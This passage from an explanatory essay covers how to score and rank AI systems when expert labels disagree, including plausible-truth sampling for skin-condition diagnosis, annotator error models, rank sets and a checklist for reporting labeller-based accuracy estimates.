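An interval around a corrected score also includes the uncertainty in the labeller's error rates, provided those rates still apply. It is still calculated as if every trusted label were correct, so it leaves out the last source of uncertainty in the table.

### Keeping disagreement in the score

Evaluators usually settle disagreements between experts by majority vote. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) criticises this practice because an image that six of ten experts call positive counts the same as one that all ten call positive. In some fields, experts disagree on many cases. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), a panel examined 792 skin tumours. At least five pathologists agreed on 720 of them, but the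 whole panel agreed on only 424. A majority label would therefore hide disagreement in 296 cases.

A simple alternative is to give each answer credit equal to the share of experts who chose it. Suppose experts are unanimous on 60 of 100 yes-or-no items and split six to four on the other 40. One system always gives the majority answer. Another gives it on all the unanimous items but only half of the disputed ones. Under majority vote, they score 1.00 and 0.80. With shared credit, they score 0.84 and 0.80, because the majority answer on a disputed item earns only 0.2 more than the minority answer.

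Vote shares do not show how much the result depends on which experts took part. For a yes-or-no question, we can estimate the chance that a much larger panel would reach the same majority answer. The table assumes that the experts vote independently and that, before the vote, every level of support in the larger panel was equally likely.

| Votes for the majority answer | Share of votes | Chance that a much larger panel has the same majority |
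|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.9995 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Asking more experts can reduce uncertainty about what the profession would say, but not the ambiguity of a photograph. If 60 of 100 experts choose the same label, the majority answer is almost settled, but the item is as disputed as when six of ten choose it.

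### Sampling plausible truths in dermatology

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to photographs of skin conditions. For each case, dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought likely, out of 419 possible ones. Earlier evaluations had converted the rankings into one label by giving a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, with tied conditions sharing the weight.

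In one case with six dermatologists, hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, received 33% of the total weight, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, received 27%. The label is therefore hemangioma, although five dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed hemangioma.

The researchers replaced the single label with many plausible ones:

1. Use a statistical model to draw a set of plausibilities for the conditions, given the dermatologists' rankings.
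2. Treat the most plausible condition in that draw as the truth.
3. Check whether the AI system's top three guesses include it.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results.

A higher reliability setting means more trust in the experts and less variation between draws. With unlimited trust, every draw gives the same truth, and the result is ordinary accuracy.

In the hemangioma case, two AI systems had hemangioma in their top three, so ordinary scoring would mark both correct. Only system B also listed melanoma. Stutz and colleagues scored the systems using two statistical models. One scatters the draws around the rank weights described above. The other, called Plackett–Luce, assumes that each dermatologist picks conditions one after another, with more plausible ones more likely to come first. It then estimates the plausibilities from the rankings. System A scored 0.52 with the rank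 weights and 0.70 with Plackett–Luce, while system B scored 0.99 and 1.00.

With a medium reliability setting, the most plausible condition was notably uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. A system's top-three accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Scores against the fixed labels were typically higher than the averages over plausible truths. When the researchers required a system's top two or three guesses to match the most plausible two or three conditions, accuracy fell much further and the ranking of the four systems changed.

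Stutz and colleagues conclude that the fixed labels severely overestimate performance. The method itself causes part of the drop, because a system that gives one answer can score at most 0.5 on a case where two conditions each win half of the draws. A system with three guesses can avoid this penalty by listing both, as system B did, so the lower top-three scores show that the systems missed plausible conditions. The systems had also learned from the same rank weights that supplied the fixed labels, which may have made those labels easier to match.

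Uncertainty about the truth also makes it unclear which cases belong in a subgroup. The researchers grouped the conditions into low, medium and high risk. This made the truth more certain on average, but many cases remained unclear. An evaluator who reports accuracy "on high-risk cases" has to decide whether to include the hemangioma case.

Two dermatologists reviewed some of the least certain cases in an informal follow-up. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to labelling mistakes. A larger panel would not resolve the cases with missing information or inconclusive images, although a follow-up test might.

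Ambiguous labels can also make a system understate its uncertainty. In conformal prediction, a system gives a set of possible answers, and developers use calibration data to make the sets large enough to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) tested this on skin conditions, with a target of 72%. When the calibration used voted labels, the sets fell short of the target by 10% on average, measured against the experts' annotations. Calibrating on sampled plausible labels removed the shortfall.

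### The choice of statistical model

One objection is that a modelled truth depends on the model. System A scored 0.52 or 0.70 on the same photograph and six opinions, depending on the model. The reliability setting also has no correct value. For example, counting each vote twice in the earlier table would raise the figure for six votes out of ten from 0.73 to 0.81.

Stutz and colleagues reply that a fixed label also depends on a model. Under their rank-weight model, using a fixed label amounts to trusting the experts without limit, an assumption evaluators seldom state. They recommend reporting results over a range of reliability settings so readers can see whether the conclusions change. Their two models also identified largely the same cases as uncertain, with a correlation of 0.9.

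The reply is a convincing defence of reporting a range, but it does not show that the range contains the true accuracy. Both models assume that experts err independently. If all six dermatologists made the same mistake, both models would assign near certainty to the wrong label. The models also cannot separate careless labelling from real ambiguity, because both appear as disagreement. Evaluators should therefore report the ordinary score next to the adjusted ones and state the assumptions on which the adjusted scores depend.

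### Splitting results by certainty

Evaluators can avoid much of this modelling by reporting separate scores for clear and disputed items. Elangovan and colleagues recommend this when experts score poorly, because the labels may be causing the low scores. In their model, an expert's expected accuracy on a mixed dataset is the average share of experts who give the majority answer.

Suppose that five experts label each item, and that they all agree on half of the items and split three to two on the rest. An expert's expected score is 1.00 on the clear items and 0.60 on the disputed ones, or 0.80 overall. A system that scores 0.90 on the clear items and 0.70 on the disputed ones also gets 0.80 overall. Reporting only the overall scores would make the system look as good as an expert and hide the fact that it gets one clear item in ten wrong.

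The measure matters too. The F1 score depends on how common the condition is, even if the experts are equally reliable. If a share m of the items is positive and an expert matches each majority label with probability p, then approximately:

expected F1 = 2 × m × p ÷ (2 × m × p + 1 − p)

With p at 0.9, expected F1 is 0.90 when 50% of items are positive, 0.64 when 10% are, and 0.15 when 1% are. On the chest X-rays with near-complete agreement, radiologists' F1 averaged 0.89 for conditions present in at least 10% of images, but 0.71 with rarer conditions included. A table of F1 scores by certainty should therefore include the share of positive items in each group. In the model, accuracy does not depend on this share.

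Five votes give only a rough measure of certainty. If 80% of all radiologists would call an image positive, five of them would be unanimous about a third of the time and split three to two about a quarter of the time. The unanimous and split groups therefore each contain a mixture of clearer and less clear images. Scores are also noisier when a group is small. With 12 disputed images, a radiologist who matches each label with probability 0.6 has about a 22% chance of matching at least nine.

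Some evaluators remove disputed cases instead. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* compared a system with six skin pathology specialists. The paper's accuracy figures for each diagnosis exclude cases on which the six split evenly, because the truth remained unclear. Excluding such cases is defensible if the report gives their number. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a high score comes from a good system or from an easier set of cases.

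### Rankings under disagreement

A ranking of systems can change with the choice of annotators even if the systems' outputs stay the same. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) measures this by ranking the systems with all the annotators, then again with random subsets of them. The stability of a scoring method is the average rank correlation between the full ranking and the subset rankings, so a value of 1 means the order never changes.

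Their own method estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement, as Dawid and Skene did. It then gives an output partial credit equal to its expected quality, instead of choosing one label. For example, suppose half of all outputs are correct. A careful annotator with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 rejects an output. Two lenient annotators, each with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.40, accept it. Majority vote gives the output full credit. If the annotators err independently, the chance that it is correct is:

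0.10 × 0.95² ÷ (0.10 × 0.95² + 0.90 × 0.60²) = 0.22

The output therefore gets a credit of 0.22. With three grades, a partly correct answer might be worth 0.5, and the credit is the average of the grades' values, weighted by their probabilities.

Bonagiri and colleagues report that majority vote produced larger score errors and less stable rankings as simulated annotators became more varied or deliberately misleading. They found their own method more stable, both in simulations and on several human-labelled datasets. They also prove that, with enough items, their ranking from a subset of annotators will match the ranking from all of them. The proof assumes that their model of the annotators is correct and that no two systems are tied.

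Two of the four datasets are weak tests of ranking because each compares only two systems. In one, the systems summarised different collections of news articles, so a difference in score could come from the articles. A stable ranking can also be wrong. Sorting systems alphabetically would always give the same ranking, and annotators who share a bias can agree on an inaccurate one.

The method computes confidence intervals by resampling items, so they do not show how scores would change with different annotators. To cover uncertainty from both items and annotators, an evaluator would need to resample annotators as well and re-estimate their error rates each time.

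### Rank sets

Even when the scores are unbiased, a numbered ranking can look more certain than the data allow. A rank set lists every rank a system could have. Ameur and colleagues build rank sets from intervals for the systems' true accuracies. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is the number of systems minus the number whose intervals lie entirely below its own.

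| System | Interval for true accuracy | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 to 0.78 | 1 or 2 |
| B | 0.62 to 0.72 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| C | 0.60 to 0.68 | 2 or 3 |
| D | 0.45 to 0.55 | 4 |

In this invented example, A is better than C and D is the worst, but the data do not show which system is best. Ranking the systems by interval midpoint would give the order A, B, C, D and hide this uncertainty.

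All the intervals must contain their true values at once. With four independent 95% intervals, the chance of that is about 81%. Using 98.75% intervals guarantees a chance of at least 95%, but makes each interval about 27% wider.

The intervals can include uncertainty from unreliable labels as well as sampling noise. If part of a system's test set has no reliable labels, the system's interval can span every accuracy that remains possible, and its rank set then includes that uncertainty. When the evaluator has trustworthy estimates for every system, comparing each pair of systems on the same items can give narrower rank sets, because differences in item difficulty cancel out.

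In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the rank sets contained every system's true rank in all 1,000 runs. Rankings built from the intervals' midpoints did so in 3.7% of runs and never recovered the exact order. However, the simulation was designed to make midpoints misleading, by shifting the intervals' centres by 0.025 in alternating directions. Perfect coverage also suggests that the sets were wider than necessary. A set that lists every rank always includes the true one, but it can't help a developer choose a system. It can only show that the choice needs more data or should depend on something else, such as price.

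### What a report should state

Fiedler says evaluators commonly report raw judge scores without corrections or confidence intervals. This claim is based on examples in earlier papers, not a count of published evaluations, so it does not show how many developers do better. In a checklist, Fiedler asks evaluators to name the quantity they estimate and the correction they use, describe the calibration data, and report the labeller's error rates with intervals. Fiedler also asks evaluators who compare systems to report the difference in the Youden index between those systems.

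The checklist does not require error rates by region or the share of test items outside the regions where anyone checked the labeller. Both are needed when the labeller is weakest on unfamiliar inputs. The number of calibration labels is no substitute. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation with 48 kinds of agent run, readers could not have learned from that number how much of the test mix lacked support.

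A report on a labeller-based score should therefore state:

- the quantity it estimates, such as true accuracy or the labeller's acceptance rate, and the inputs to which it applies;
- the raw score, the corrected score and the method of correction;
- the source of the calibration items, including which system produced the outputs, how the evaluator selected them, and whether several systems share the same calibration;
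- the labeller's sensitivity and specificity in each region, with the number of trusted labels behind them;
- the share of test items outside the checked regions;
- which sources of uncertainty the interval covers;
- how often experts disagreed, and how the score changes if the disputed labels change.

Fiedler adds that when the labeller's error rates look bad, evaluators should weaken their claims rather than search for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

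### A model report

The following report uses the running example with 2,000 test items and a random audit of 200. The details about expert disagreement are new and, like the example, invented.

> The system's estimated accuracy is 0.60 ± 0.05 (95% interval) on a test set of 2,000 items, half familiar and half unfamiliar. Its estimated accuracy is 0.80 ± 0.05 on the familiar items and 0.40 ± 0.09 on the unfamiliar ones. The labeller accepted 72.5% of the outputs, which overstates accuracy. Experts labelled 200 outputs without seeing the labeller's verdicts, and every test item had a 10% chance of selection. In this audit, the labeller accepted 76 of 80 correct outputs on familiar items and 38 of 40 on unfamiliar items. It rejected 19 of 20 incorrect outputs on familiar items but only 30 of 60 on unfamiliar items. The estimate combines the expert labels with the labeller's verdicts on all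 2,000 items, using augmented inverse-probability weighting with predictions by region and verdict, and uses no older calibration data. No test items were outside the checked regions, but the result does not apply to kinds of input that are missing from the test set. The interval covers the choice of test and audited items and random variation in the system's answers and the labeller's verdicts. It does not cover mistakes by the experts. A second expert disagreed with the first on 10 of the 200 outputs, all on unfamiliar items. Deciding all 10 against the system would lower the estimate to 0.57, and deciding all 10 in its favour would raise it to 0.62.

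Readers can see from the counts that the estimate of specificity on familiar items depends on only 20 incorrect outputs. If the evaluator had only old calibration data from familiar items, the report would have to state that 50% of the test items were outside the checked regions and give the range of 0.40 to 0.90 instead of the estimate.
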